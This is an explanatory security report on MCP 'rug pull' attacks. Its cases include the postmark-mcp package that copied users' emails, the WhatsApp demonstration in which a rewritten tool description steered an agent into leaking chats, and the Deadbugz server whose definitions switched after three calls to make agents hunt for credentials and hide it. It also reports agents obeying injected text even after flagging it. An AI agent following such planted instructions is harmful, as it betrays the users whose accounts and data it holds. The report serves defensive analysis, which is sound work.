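Deleting the package prevented new installations, but existing copies kept running and copying emails until their users uninstalled them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that users commonly run the latest version of a server by default. Those users had received the malicious line through an automatic update, but no later update removed it.

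### How many users lost email

Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that 20% of these were in active use and that each was a separate organisation, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi presented the result as a guess and had no measurements to support the 20% or the number of emails.

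The figure of 1,500 downloads a week also describes one short burst rather than a steady audience. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which is compatible with the weekly figure because the package was available for less than two weeks. Some of those 1,643 downloads were presumably of clean versions.

Not every download represents a person, either. npm's old blog post *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry's counts include build servers, mirrors and robots that download every package for analysis, and that dozens of servers copy each new package immediately. The version numbers of postmark-mcp run from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18. If all 19 versions appeared on npm and each drew 40 automatic copies, those copies would account for 760 downloads, nearly half the total. The count can also be too low, because npm does not count installations from a copy that a user or company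 has already stored. On balance, Koi's figure of 300 organisations is probably too high.

Later reports misstated Koi's estimate. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Koi had taken 20% of 15,000 users, which would be 3,000, not 300. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* gave 3,000 to 15,000 as the total number of exposed emails, but Koi had meant the number per day. The article added that the real scope was unknown and might have been smaller. Neither Koi nor Snyk names an organisation that lost email.

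### Was it a rug pull?

Writers disagree about whether the Postmark MCP case was a rug pull. PolicyLayer excludes it, arguing that the package was already compromised when people first installed it and that no definition changed after approval. Yet in its own guide, PolicyLayer counts changed behaviour behind an unchanged definition as a form of rug pull. PromptRiskDB's *Poisoned Postmark MCP Server Email Exfiltration*, which reproduces an entry from a MITRE catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes organisations that received the malicious version when they upgraded.

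Each account fits some of the victims. Suppose a user installed version 1.0.12 on 16 September and updated two days later. That user approved a harmless tool that then became malicious, which is a rug pull. A user who first installed the package on 20 September would have got the malicious code immediately, so for them the attack was impersonation with a back door. A user who installed version 1.0.12 and never updated would have lost nothing.

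The same release can therefore be a rug pull for some users and not for others, depending on what each had approved. In this case, victims who had never approved a clean version may have been more common, because the package was clean for about two days and malicious for about eight, but none of the reports breaks down the downloads by version.

In an organisation, the people who approve a tool may not be the people who install it. If a security team reviewed version 1.0.12 and an employee relied on that review to install version 1.0.16, the tool had changed since the organisation approved it, even though it was new to the employee.

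Comparing the new version with an approved one could have protected the first user, but the second had no approved version to compare it with. Checking whether Postmark had published the package could have protected both.

### Why comparing definitions cannot reveal the change

A client that stored the definition of `sendEmail` and compared it after every update would have found nothing. This is not a fault in any particular client. It follows from four steps:

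1. When a client compares definitions, it has only the old definition and the new one to go on.
2. The definition does not determine the implementation, so two different programs can have the same definition.
3. In behaviour modification, the old and new definitions are identical.
4. The comparison therefore receives the same information whether the code has changed or not, and it must give the same answer in both cases.

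The client misses the attack if that answer is "unchanged", but if it is "changed", the client also flags every unmodified tool.

Developers write a tool's definition, and MCP has no mechanism that forces the code to match it. MCP's Python development kit can generate a tool's description automatically, but it takes the text from the developer's comments rather than analysing what the code does.

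Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers with the tools' code. They found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. On 400 real tools with verified answers, the method caught 192 of 197 mismatches and wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 accurate tools. If its error rates were the same across the full set, some of the 1,907 findings would be false alarms, but well over a thousand would be real mismatches.

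Most of these mismatches look like poor documentation. About three-quarters concerned the tool's main function, and the most common problem was a description that promised features the code did not have. Undeclared side effects made up the other quarter. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. An accurate definition at approval also does not guarantee that later code will match it.

A stricter comparison of tool definitions still cannot detect a change in the code alone. An unchanged definition has the same hash, and a signature shows who supplied the text but not what the code does. To detect such a change, the client needs information from outside the definition. The client's developers could ask servers to include a fingerprint of their code, but the operator of a remote server would supply that fingerprint and could keep sending the old one after changing the code.

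Ameur and colleagues demonstrated the problem in staged tests of SchemaCaps, their method for detecting widened schemas. They used a server for sending reports and deploying software, and tried several attacks against six rules for handling updates. One rule accepted everything, one pinned the definition, one checked only compatibility, and the other three were variants of SchemaCaps. Pinning and the default version of SchemaCaps both blocked all four attacks that changed the schema. An attack that changed the server's behaviour but not its schema succeeded against all six rules.

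The test used a script in place of a language model, and its four steps guaranteed the outcome, so it illustrates the argument but does not measure how often such attacks succeed. The mathematical proof covers the schema. Extending it to a tool's real effects requires assuming that the server never does more than the arguments permit, and a hidden change in behaviour breaks that assumption.

Pinning the whole definition can still catch an attacker who changes the code and the description at the same time. SchemaCaps would miss this because it ignores edits to descriptions so that users get fewer questions.

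### Code the user can inspect and code the user cannot

A defender can check a local package's code as well as its definition, because the code is on the user's disk. Snyk found the added address by comparing two versions of a file. Anyone with both packages could have done the same before updating, without knowing anything about the developer.

Automated tools can help with this. Shi and colleagues prepared 40 test tools that sent out sensitive data without declaring it. Their program, which compares each tool's code with its description, caught all 40. Bandit, a general security checker for Python code, caught 31, while Agent Scan, an MCP scanner, raised a sufficiently serious alert for only 5. But their program needs a description, so they excluded 2,170 tools that had none, and would have excluded `sendEmail` too. Comparing old and new code does not require a description.

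A user who has a server's files may still not have all of its code. Some servers download part of their code each time they run. In one scenario from Shen and colleagues, an attacker breaks into the online service that hosts this code and replaces the code, while the package on the user's disk stays the same. The libraries a package uses can also change while the package's version stays the same. Many local servers, like Postmark's, pass the real work to an online service whose code the user never receives.

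The user of a remote server has no files to compare, and the operator can run one version of the code for a reviewer's account and another for everyone else. Public listings do not solve this problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry, notes that the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so changes in behaviour cannot be detected from its data. Among servers with more than one listed version, 4.2% had moved to a different host, and the registry had no way to notify the clients that used them.

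An attack through a remote server can also be harder to investigate afterwards. Koi had saved its evidence before the developer deleted postmark-mcp, and Snyk could still publish the malicious file. The operator of a remote server could restore the old code and leave outsiders with nothing to examine. Publicly known cases of behaviour modification may therefore include too few remote servers. Once discovered, however, an attack through a remote server is easier to stop, because taking the server offline ends the attack for every user at once, whereas each user of postmark-mcp had to find and remove their own copy.

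## Rewritten tool descriptions

A provider can change a tool's description without changing its code or arguments. Suppose Daily Wallpaper still fetches a picture every morning, with the same access and schema, but its description now includes instructions for handling the user's email. The agent may follow those instructions. This attack does not fit neatly under silent capability expansion or behaviour modification, because it changes the agent's behaviour rather than the tool's.

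### Why a description can steer an agent

Ordinary programs do not read documentation. A programmer who wants to use a mapping service reads its manual and writes code that requests a route. If somebody later rewrites the manual, the finished program still sends the same request.

An agent chooses each step based on the text in its model's context, which includes the tool definitions from every connected server, the application's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier calls. According to *ChainWatch*, the model treats tool descriptions as trusted input when it plans. It can hardly ignore them, because it would then struggle to use any tool it had not seen in training.

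Descriptions can also give legitimate instructions about other tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports harmless examples on public MCP servers, including a description that tells the model to use `read_text_file` instead. MCP doesn't limit a description to its own tool, so text from one server can change how the agent uses a tool from another.

A rewritten tool description takes effect once the client has loaded it, even if the agent never calls the tool. An investigator who searches the record of tool calls may therefore find no calls to that tool. By contrast, postmark-mcp could copy an email only when the agent sent one through it.

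Developers can also write a description of each argument in the input schema, and the model reads these descriptions when it fills in the arguments. An update can therefore add new instructions to the schema without changing the values it accepts.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the best-known example, from April 2025. The researchers connected an agent in Cursor to two MCP servers. One was trusted and could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a single tool, which returned a random fact of the day.

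The trivia server supplied an innocent description when it first started, and the user approved the tool. On its second start, it supplied a different description under the same name. The new description gave the agent a false technical reason to send WhatsApp messages to a number the attacker controlled and to include the user's earlier chats. The agent complied the next time it sent a message, and the attacker received whatever chat history was already in the model's context.

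The agent never called the trivia tool, and the two servers never communicated. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, because the agent sent the messages from the user's own account. Invariant Labs pointed out that isolating the trivia server from the rest of the computer would not have helped either, since the attack relied only on the agent following instructions.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog identified the recipient only by phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong. The user also had to scroll through the message to see the stolen chats.

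The researchers also tried the attack without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it in a list of chats. They had to adapt the wording and found this version slightly harder. They suggested that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. If so, a description is an especially good place for an attacker to put instructions. Still, the WhatsApp attack shows that avoiding untrusted servers does not remove the risk. Both experiments were demonstrations, and Invariant Labs gave no success rate for either.

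### The agent as a confused deputy

Security researchers call this kind of failure a confused deputy, meaning that a trusted program uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. For example, a backup program may have permission to read every file on a server. An employee who cannot open the payroll files asks the program to copy them into the employee's own folder. The program checks only its own permission to read the files, so it makes the copy.

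In the WhatsApp demonstration, the agent was a confused deputy. The user had given it permission to send messages, and it used that permission for the attacker. The WhatsApp server could not detect the misuse because the call came from the authorized agent with valid credentials. The client knew which server had supplied each description, but an MCP call does not record which text led the model to make it.

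### Did the tool gain any power?

The new description gave the trivia server no new permissions. The server could reach the same files, network connections and accounts as before, and it had been able to put text in front of the model from the first day. The tool's own action did not need to change either. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines a rug pull as a change in a tool's behaviour from one version to another. Read literally, that definition excludes a trivia tool that keeps returning facts.

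The rewrite greatly expanded what the attacker could bring about. The provider could tell the user about computer viruses before the rewrite, and could obtain the user's private messages after it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly states that changes after approval, including changed descriptions, convert approved access into unauthorised capabilities.

The two answers measure different things. Let P_s stand for everything the provider's server can do, and P_a for everything the agent can do with all its connected tools. What the provider can bring about, R, lies between two limits:

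P_s ⊆ R ⊆ P_s ∪ P_a

A permission check measures the tool's own permissions (P_s), which rewriting its description doesn't change. How far the tool's actual reach (R) extends beyond those permissions depends on how readily the model follows the provider's text. The agent's total permissions (P_a) grow whenever the user connects another tool, so an old trivia server becomes more dangerous when its user adds a banking tool.

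The label "silent capability expansion" applies only if the client stored the approved description, not just the tool's name, because the term requires a recorded limit. The growth in R matters more to a defender than the label, because the harm comes from that growth.

### Where a check must sit

If the tool has gained no new capabilities, inspecting the server will not reveal the attack. A sandbox and a comparison of accepted arguments would correctly show no change, and a code review would find only the new text. The client must compare each description with the text the user approved when it passes the description to the model, for instance by using a stored hash of the approved text.

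Few clients are known to flag changes to a tool's description. Ameur and colleagues found that MCP's Python and TypeScript development kits use a changed definition without warning. The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Desktop and for Cursor does not explain what happens after such a change. Shaikh and Montaruli examined eleven frameworks for building agents and found none that compares a tool's description with the version it fetched before.

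A client could also scan descriptions for suspicious wording, without needing an earlier copy. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which most of seven MCP clients had no such check. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine legitimately mentioned another tool from the same server. Such a scanner can stop the crudest attacks, but it cannot replace a comparison with the approved text.

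If the attacker can use the agent's other tools, the client also needs to check those tools. In the WhatsApp case, it would examine the recipient and full contents of each outgoing message. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) identifies two points where a person can intervene. The application can ask the user before it forwards a call, or the server that receives the call can send the user a question, if the application supports this. The decision must come from outside the model, because a model that has accepted false instructions may also approve its own call.

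Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people, mostly developers and researchers, about MCP security for *Beyond the Protocol*. Nine said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses.

Software developers also disagree about who should carry out these checks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host application should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes a widely used framework, replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and that an attacker would already have to control one. In this reply, Microsoft assumes that a server stays trustworthy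 after the user connects it, and a rug pull exploits that assumption.

### Experiments on earlier models

Researchers have seldom tested the full sequence, in which a user approves one description and the server later supplies another. Song and colleagues describe it but did not test it separately, because its final stage works the same way as an attack present from the start. This is reasonable for the model, which normally begins a new session without the old description, but it leaves open whether the client would notice the change or ask the user for approval again.

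The researchers tested two related attacks on five models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the tool-poisoning test, a tool's description contained hidden instructions about that tool, such as telling the agent to report a false price. In the "puppet attack", the description changed how the agent used a trusted tool from another server, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. The paper gives the number of attempts per model as both 10 and 30, but its percentages are consistent only with 30.

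In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a tool description that changes after installation. The attack worked in eight of ten runs on a model they do not name. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 44% to 97%.

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for rug pulls in three applications. The server in that test behaved harmlessly at first and then began stealing data, but the paper does not mention any change to its description, so the result concerns behaviour modification more than rewritten text. The paper's test of "tool shadowing" is closer to the WhatsApp case, because a malicious description led the agent to alter what a legitimate tool had returned.

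| Experiment | Model or application | Runs for each | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: description misuses its own tool | Five models | 30 | 10% to 97%, average 64% |
| Song and colleagues: description steers another server's tool | The same five models | 30 | 0% to 90%, average 52% |
| Guo and colleagues: description changes after installation | Not named | 10 | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues: server turns malicious after a harmless start | Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5; OpenAI with GPT-4.1; Cursor | 15 | 93%; 73%; 93% |
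| Yang and colleagues: description alters a legitimate tool's output | The same three | 15 | 20%; 53%; 7% |

Yang and colleagues attribute Cursor's low rate of 7% to a limit on repeated tool calls within a single turn, so it is not evidence that Cursor recognised the attack. All the models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures measure how easily the attacks worked on those models and are not estimates for current ones.

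### Results from July 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in July 2026, using the eleven frameworks and a direct connection with no framework. Each agent received a harmless task and had access to two MCP servers. One provided ordinary file and web request tools, and the other supplied malicious text, most often in tool descriptions. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's workspace and set up a server to receive stolen data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a call that furthered the attack, such as one addressed to the receiving server, even if no secret arrived.

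Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of 9,215 completed tests. The secret reached the receiving server in about an eighth of those successes. Many of the other calls went to dummy tools that could not transmit anything, so the experiment could not have recorded a theft in those cases.

Failure rates varied widely by model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of tests, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 1.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon's Nova Pro in 49.7%. The choice of framework mattered much less, and nine of the twelve set-ups had overall failure rates between 23% and 26%.

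The study gives no separate rate for descriptions that change after approval. The frameworks fetched the tool list at most once per session, so the tests also cannot show what happens when a description changes mid-session. They do indicate how likely each model is to follow malicious text that a client has let through.

### Will better models ignore malicious descriptions?

Results for the 2025 generation suggest that making models more capable does not by itself stop them from obeying malicious tool descriptions. Song and colleagues found that models with stronger tool skills tended to be more vulnerable. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models followed malicious descriptions in over 89% of cases, while attacks on some weaker models failed because those models could not carry out multi-step instructions. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports a similar pattern in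 MCPTox, a set of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers. Zong and colleagues also found that models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks.

Anthropic is an exception to this pattern in the July 2026 figures. Its three newest models in the study were all below 2%, compared with 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% with Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% with Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a provider's investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age.

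Tests on browser agents also show uneven progress. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two older models with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using tools that web pages offer to agents. Five of its attacks relied on the wording of a tool's description. For three of them, the average success rate was 13 to 18 percentage points lower on the newer models, falling from 74% to 59% in one case. The fourth averaged 36% on both groups, and the fifth failed on every model.

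The 45 scenarios in the July study came from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, so an attacker who adapts might do better. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested this with an automated search for messages that falsely claim the authority to delete files. None of its 900 attempts worked on Claude Sonnet 5, but the search found a message that worked on the older GPT-4.1-mini in all 120 new tasks. This is good evidence of improvement, although GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the messages used against Sonnet 5, and a stronger attacker might have succeeded.

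Shaikh and Montaruli found that in 4 of the 10 tests Claude Sonnet 5 failed, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues informally that some attacks will remain however good the model is. An attacker can make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, such as an email stating that a department head has approved a refund. The agent cannot verify the claim when it decides. If it rejects all such claims, it will refuse legitimate requests, and if it accepts them, it will sometimes obey an attacker. In one of the paper's tests, fixed attacks fooled an email assistant less than 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that varied this kind of context succeeded 96.7% of the time.

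Their experiments used emails, but the argument also applies to tool descriptions. A description might say that all messages must now go through a new gateway. An honest provider could have good reason to write this, and the model cannot tell from the text whether it is true. This problem is limited to agents without independent evidence. A client that kept the approved description can see that the sentence was added after the user agreed to the tool, and can ask the user about it before the model reads it.

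## Delayed activation

In delayed activation, a tool behaves harmlessly until people trust it or use it widely, and then turns malicious. The delay can last minutes or years. In a small example, the trivia server in the WhatsApp demonstration supplied its malicious description only on its second start, after the user had approved a harmless one.

Attackers create the delay in two ways. In the update-delivered form, they publish a harmless tool and add malicious code later, so tests and code reviews done before the update have nothing to find. In the built-in form, the malicious code is present from the start but stays inactive until a trigger, such as a date, a number of calls or a signal from a remote server. A code reviewer could find it before it does any harm.

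*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates the implant, which is the hidden rule, from the trigger that activates it. Different people may supply the two, and blocking one trigger leaves the implant in place, where another trigger could activate it. Matsuoka's list includes triggers more complex than a date or a fixed phrase, such as the organisation or language an agent works in, the permissions a tool holds, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

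### Triggers set in advance

An attacker can set a trigger years in advance, as happened with a set of packages on NuGet, the public registry for Microsoft's .NET software. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes twelve packages that one account published in 2023 and 2024. Three were harmless, and the other nine worked as advertised but also contained about twenty malicious lines among thousands of working ones. Most of these nine packages help programs use databases. Their code checks whether a set date in August 2027 or November 2028 has passed. After that date, each database query has about a one in five chance of crashing the whole program.

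Pandya's employer, the security company Socket, reported the packages to NuGet in November 2025, 21 months before the earliest trigger date. By then, the packages had 9,488 downloads. Anyone who looked at the code during the delay could have found the evidence.

The ninth package, for industrial controllers, works on a much shorter schedule. It can crash a program immediately, but it also lets commands to the controller succeed for the first 30 to 90 minutes, after which most silently fail. An engineer who sent only a few commands just after installing the package might have concluded that it worked.

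Some attacks combine the two forms. Koi Security's *Inside GhostPoster* describes 17 Firefox extensions, some of which hid a small loader in their logo image. The loader did nothing except fetch the main malicious code from the attacker's server. A reviewer could find the loader in advance, but not the code it would fetch, which the attacker could change at any time.

### The Deadbugz campaign

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report from the company Pillar Security, describes the clearest case of a built-in trigger in an MCP server, which dates from August 2026. The server, called productivity-suite, had two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Both worked normally at first. The server counted each client's tool calls, and after the third, it returned different tool definitions the next time the client requested them. The new definitions contained instructions for the agent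 to look for sensitive files on the user's computer, such as login keys and cloud credentials, and to hide this from the user.

The server changed its prompts in the same way. In MCP, a prompt is a message template that a server offers to the AI application.

The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's files that its maintainers can merge or reject. On 10 August, one account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen added the address of the remote server to a project's MCP configuration. Four added a command that would run a hidden Python file on the developer's own computer, and two submitted the server to directories or listings.

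Such a change looks routine. If a maintainer had merged one, developers who used the project's configuration could have connected to a server they would never have chosen themselves, without looking into it.

When Fogel reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had been merged through GitHub. Maintainers can also copy a proposed change by hand, so this does not quite prove that nobody adopted the server, but Fogel names no victims.

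The attacker had also published the server's source code, including the counter and the malicious text. Fogel sent harmless requests to the live server and confirmed that its responses changed as the published code specified.

### Whether Deadbugz was a rug pull

The same version of productivity-suite produced both the harmless responses and the malicious ones. On a narrow reading, the tool did not change after approval, and Deadbugz was simply a malicious server that a hurried reviewer might not have recognised.

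Most published definitions are broader. Shen and colleagues include servers that change their behaviour "over time or after an update", so an update is not essential. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence for agents, applies the term to a test server that turns malicious at a random point between its fifth and fifteenth call. The broader usage better fits what the client can observe. If the client shows the user one tool definition and later receives another under the same name, it cannot detect whether the operator replaced the program or the program reached a preset number of calls.

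As with postmark-mcp, whether the switch was a rug pull also depends on what an organisation had approved. It would be a rug pull for an organisation that approved the two original definitions. An organisation that approved a specific version of the source code would still have had that version, and its reviewers would have missed the counter. Pinning the version would not have helped either, since the approved version was already malicious.

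Comparing tool definitions, as Fogel recommends, would have revealed the switch, because the attack had to give the model new text. Clients should also compare prompts, because an attacker could otherwise avoid detection by changing only the prompts.

A client that fetched the tool list only once per session, like the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, would have accidentally protected its users until the next session because it would have kept the harmless definitions.

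### Clean versions first

Browser extensions provide better evidence of delayed activation delivered through updates. In *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) examined 5,551 Chrome extensions with AI-related names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025. They found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions and added 187 from earlier reports. Of the combined 341, they counted 29 with a generative AI theme.

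They trace a change from clean to malicious in detail for only one of these, "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant", which imitated DeepSeek's official product. Versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2 contained no malicious code. Version 3.0.1 passed users' questions to the real DeepSeek service and displayed its answers, as advertised, but it also contacted a server that the attacker used to send commands.

The researchers could reconstruct this history because an independent service, Chrome-Stats, had kept the old versions. Comparing them was much harder than Snyk's comparison of two postmark-mcp releases, where the change was one added line. The attacker had scrambled the extension's main script, about 8,000 lines long, in a new way, so large parts differed between versions. The real changes included a settings block containing the address of the attacker's server.

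The extension had only about 350 installations, so this attacker did not wait for a large audience. Seetharam and colleagues suggest that the clean versions may have helped the extension pass Google's review and gain users' trust. Chrome's current rules may also encourage attackers to use updates, because extensions are forbidden from running code downloaded from elsewhere. Any new code should therefore arrive in a package that Google can review.

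Other extensions took much longer to turn malicious. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*, five extensions with 300,000 users operated normally until mid-2024, when an update made them download and run new code every hour. (The 4.3 million in the title includes a separate spyware operation.) Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) reports that three of the five had been available since 2018 or 2019. One of these three, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installations.

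A researcher at Koi, which uncovered the operation, described a deliberate strategy of building trust, gathering users and then attacking through a single update. The extension's five years of legitimate operation fit that account, but they do not show that the attack was planned from the beginning, because the developer could also have changed their mind or sold the extension.

### What testing before approval can find

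If a tool turns malicious after a fixed number of calls, an organisation that makes fewer calls when testing it before approval will miss the change. Deadbugz required only three calls, but the malicious text appeared in the tool list, so the tester also had to request the list again afterwards. A tester who made a hundred calls but checked only the results could have missed it. The server also counted each client's calls separately, so a hundred testers who made two calls each would have found nothing.

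A random trigger gives the tester a chance on every call. If it fires with probability p on each call, independently of the others, the chance that it fires at least once in n calls is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger has a 0.01 probability of firing on each call, ten test calls have a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of setting it off at least once. A tester would need 299 calls to have a 95% chance.

| When the tool turns malicious | Chance that ten test calls reveal it | Calls needed for at least 95% |
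|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.2 on each call | 89.3% | 14 |
| With probability 0.1 on each call | 65.1% | 29 |
| With probability 0.01 on each call | 9.6% | 299 |
| With probability 0.001 on each call | 1.0% | 2,995 |
| On the 51st call | 0% | 51 |
| On a date after the test | 0% | No number is enough |
| After a later update | 0% | No number is enough |

The same formula shows how little a short, clean test proves. After ten calls without incident, a tester cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a trigger that fires on a quarter of all calls. After 299 clean calls, they can rule out a trigger that fires on 1% of calls or more, but only if it fires at random. A trigger that depends on a particular customer's name appearing in an argument would stay dormant through a million calls that didn't include that name.

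Testers can sometimes make a hidden trigger more likely to fire by changing the test conditions. For the database packages on NuGet, they could set the test computer's clock to 2029. Each query would then have about a one in five chance of causing a crash, and 14 queries would probably be enough to cause one. This works only if the tester suspects a date trigger and the tool reads the time from a clock the tester controls, which is not the case when the tool runs on a remote server that uses its operator's clock.

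GhostPoster shows what a longer test would involve. Koi Security found that the malware stayed inactive for at least six days after installation, waited 48 hours between contacts with its server, and fetched the malicious code on only 10% of those contacts. A tester with a single copy would need 29 contacts for a 95% chance of seeing the code arrive, which would take about two months. If each copy makes its random choice independently, the tester could instead install 29 copies and watch them for little more than a week, although extra copies would not help detect malware that activates on a fixed date any sooner.

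Real tests are often much shorter. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent), ran each suspicious skill for up to 60 seconds. It left 4,130 candidates unconfirmed and acknowledges that an unknown number of them may be dormant threats. Many others may be harmless skills that the initial search flagged by mistake.

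Rare triggers become easier to notice when many people use a tool. If 1,000 users each make 20 calls a day to a tool that misbehaves on a random 1% of calls, it will misbehave about 200 times a day. Such a tool can pass a ten-call test, but it will leave evidence throughout the user base soon after release. A tool triggered by a date or an update leaves no such evidence before it activates.

Checks that continue after approval can catch what earlier tests miss. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the server switches to malicious behaviour at some point from the fifth to the fifteenth call. If each of those points is equally likely, ten test calls would reveal the switch in 6 of 11 cases. Agents without a defence stopped none of these attacks. With MCPShield, which keeps examining a server's behaviour while the agent uses it, six language models stopped between 79% and 98% of them on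 average.

If an attack arrives in an update after the test, the length of the test makes no difference. A longer test may even make the organisation more confident in a provider who plans to betray it.

### What reading the code can find

Code review can find a trigger without setting it off. The strongest results come from formal verification, which uses mathematical analysis to determine whether any input could lead to a forbidden outcome. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) applies this to programs for industrial controllers. The researchers tested their tool on 155 simple programs in which they had planted hidden triggers and 155 harmless ones. It found every trigger, typically in less than a tenth of a second, and raised no false alarms.

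On another set of 150 malicious programs, the tool found 149 triggers when the programs used only linear arithmetic, but only 73 of 150 in a version with more complex calculations. It found all 50 timers in that version, and most of the triggers it missed depended on particular inputs or fault codes. A reviewer of MCP servers should expect worse results, because controller programs are small and follow a restricted format, whereas an MCP server may contain thousands of lines and several libraries.

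*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examines 6,420 malicious packages from the JavaScript registry and finds that 80.3% used no technique to avoid detection. Among the rest, the hardest to catch were packages that first checked what kind of computer they were running on, and detectors caught an average of 39.5% of these. The sample contains only packages already identified as malicious, so it probably underrepresents those that hide well.

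None of this helps the user of a remote server whose code only the operator can read. Deadbugz was unusual because its author published the evidence.

### Why an attacker would wait

Short and long delays serve different purposes. The three-call threshold in Deadbugz could hide the attack from a quick inspection while barely delaying it, because an ordinary user might make three calls within minutes. Waiting for years can also help a tool pass inspection, but its main benefit to the attacker is more victims.

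Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, formally model when to use a concealed capability. They consider a state that knows of a secret weakness in a rival's computers. The state knows what it could gain by using the weakness today, but only how likely various future gains are. Using the weakness may expose it, while waiting gives the rival time to fix it.

The model calls the chance that the capability survives until the next period persistence (P) if the attacker holds it back, and stealth (S) if the attacker uses it. The attacker acts only when the stakes, s, reach a chosen threshold, T. The average gain on those occasions is G(T), and w discounts future gains because a later payoff is worth less. If q is the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, the value of the capability, V, is:

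V = q × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − q) × wPV

The first part covers periods in which the attacker acts, and the second covers those in which the attacker waits. Solving for V gives:

V = qG(T) / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll, so the stakes are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. They set w to 0.9 and stealth (S) to half of persistence (P). If persistence is only 0.1, the attacker should act whatever the die shows, because the capability will probably be gone by the next roll. At 0.8, the attacker should wait for a 3 or higher, and at 1.0, for a 4 or higher. High stealth favours acting sooner, because there is little reason to save a capability that is likely to survive being used.

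When the stakes never change, an attacker gains little by waiting, so the best policy is to act as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who profit from stolen credit card details. A recent campaign against MCP users fits this prediction. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and installed malware before the agent made its first tool call. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the attackers' 23 cryptocurrency wallets had received about $49,900 since February.

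The model does not cover a tool with a growing audience. Its stakes vary by chance from one period to the next, but a tool's audience next month depends on its audience this month. Axelrod and Iliev call such stakes path dependent and leave them out of the model.

A simpler calculation can show how growth affects the decision. Let U(t) be the number of users after t months and h the monthly chance that the attacker loses the opportunity, because somebody discovers the plan or removes the tool. If the attacker can strike only once, the expected number of victims is:

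V(t) = U(t) × (1 − h)ᵗ

Waiting another month is worthwhile as long as U(t + 1) × (1 − h) is greater than U(t), meaning the audience grows fast enough to make up for the added risk. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the tool gains 1,000 users every month.

| Months before the attack | Expected victims if h = 2% | Expected victims if h = 10% | Expected victims if h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
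| 1 | 980 | 900 | 500 |
| 5 | 4,520 | 2,952 | 156 |
| 10 | 8,171 | 3,487 | 10 |
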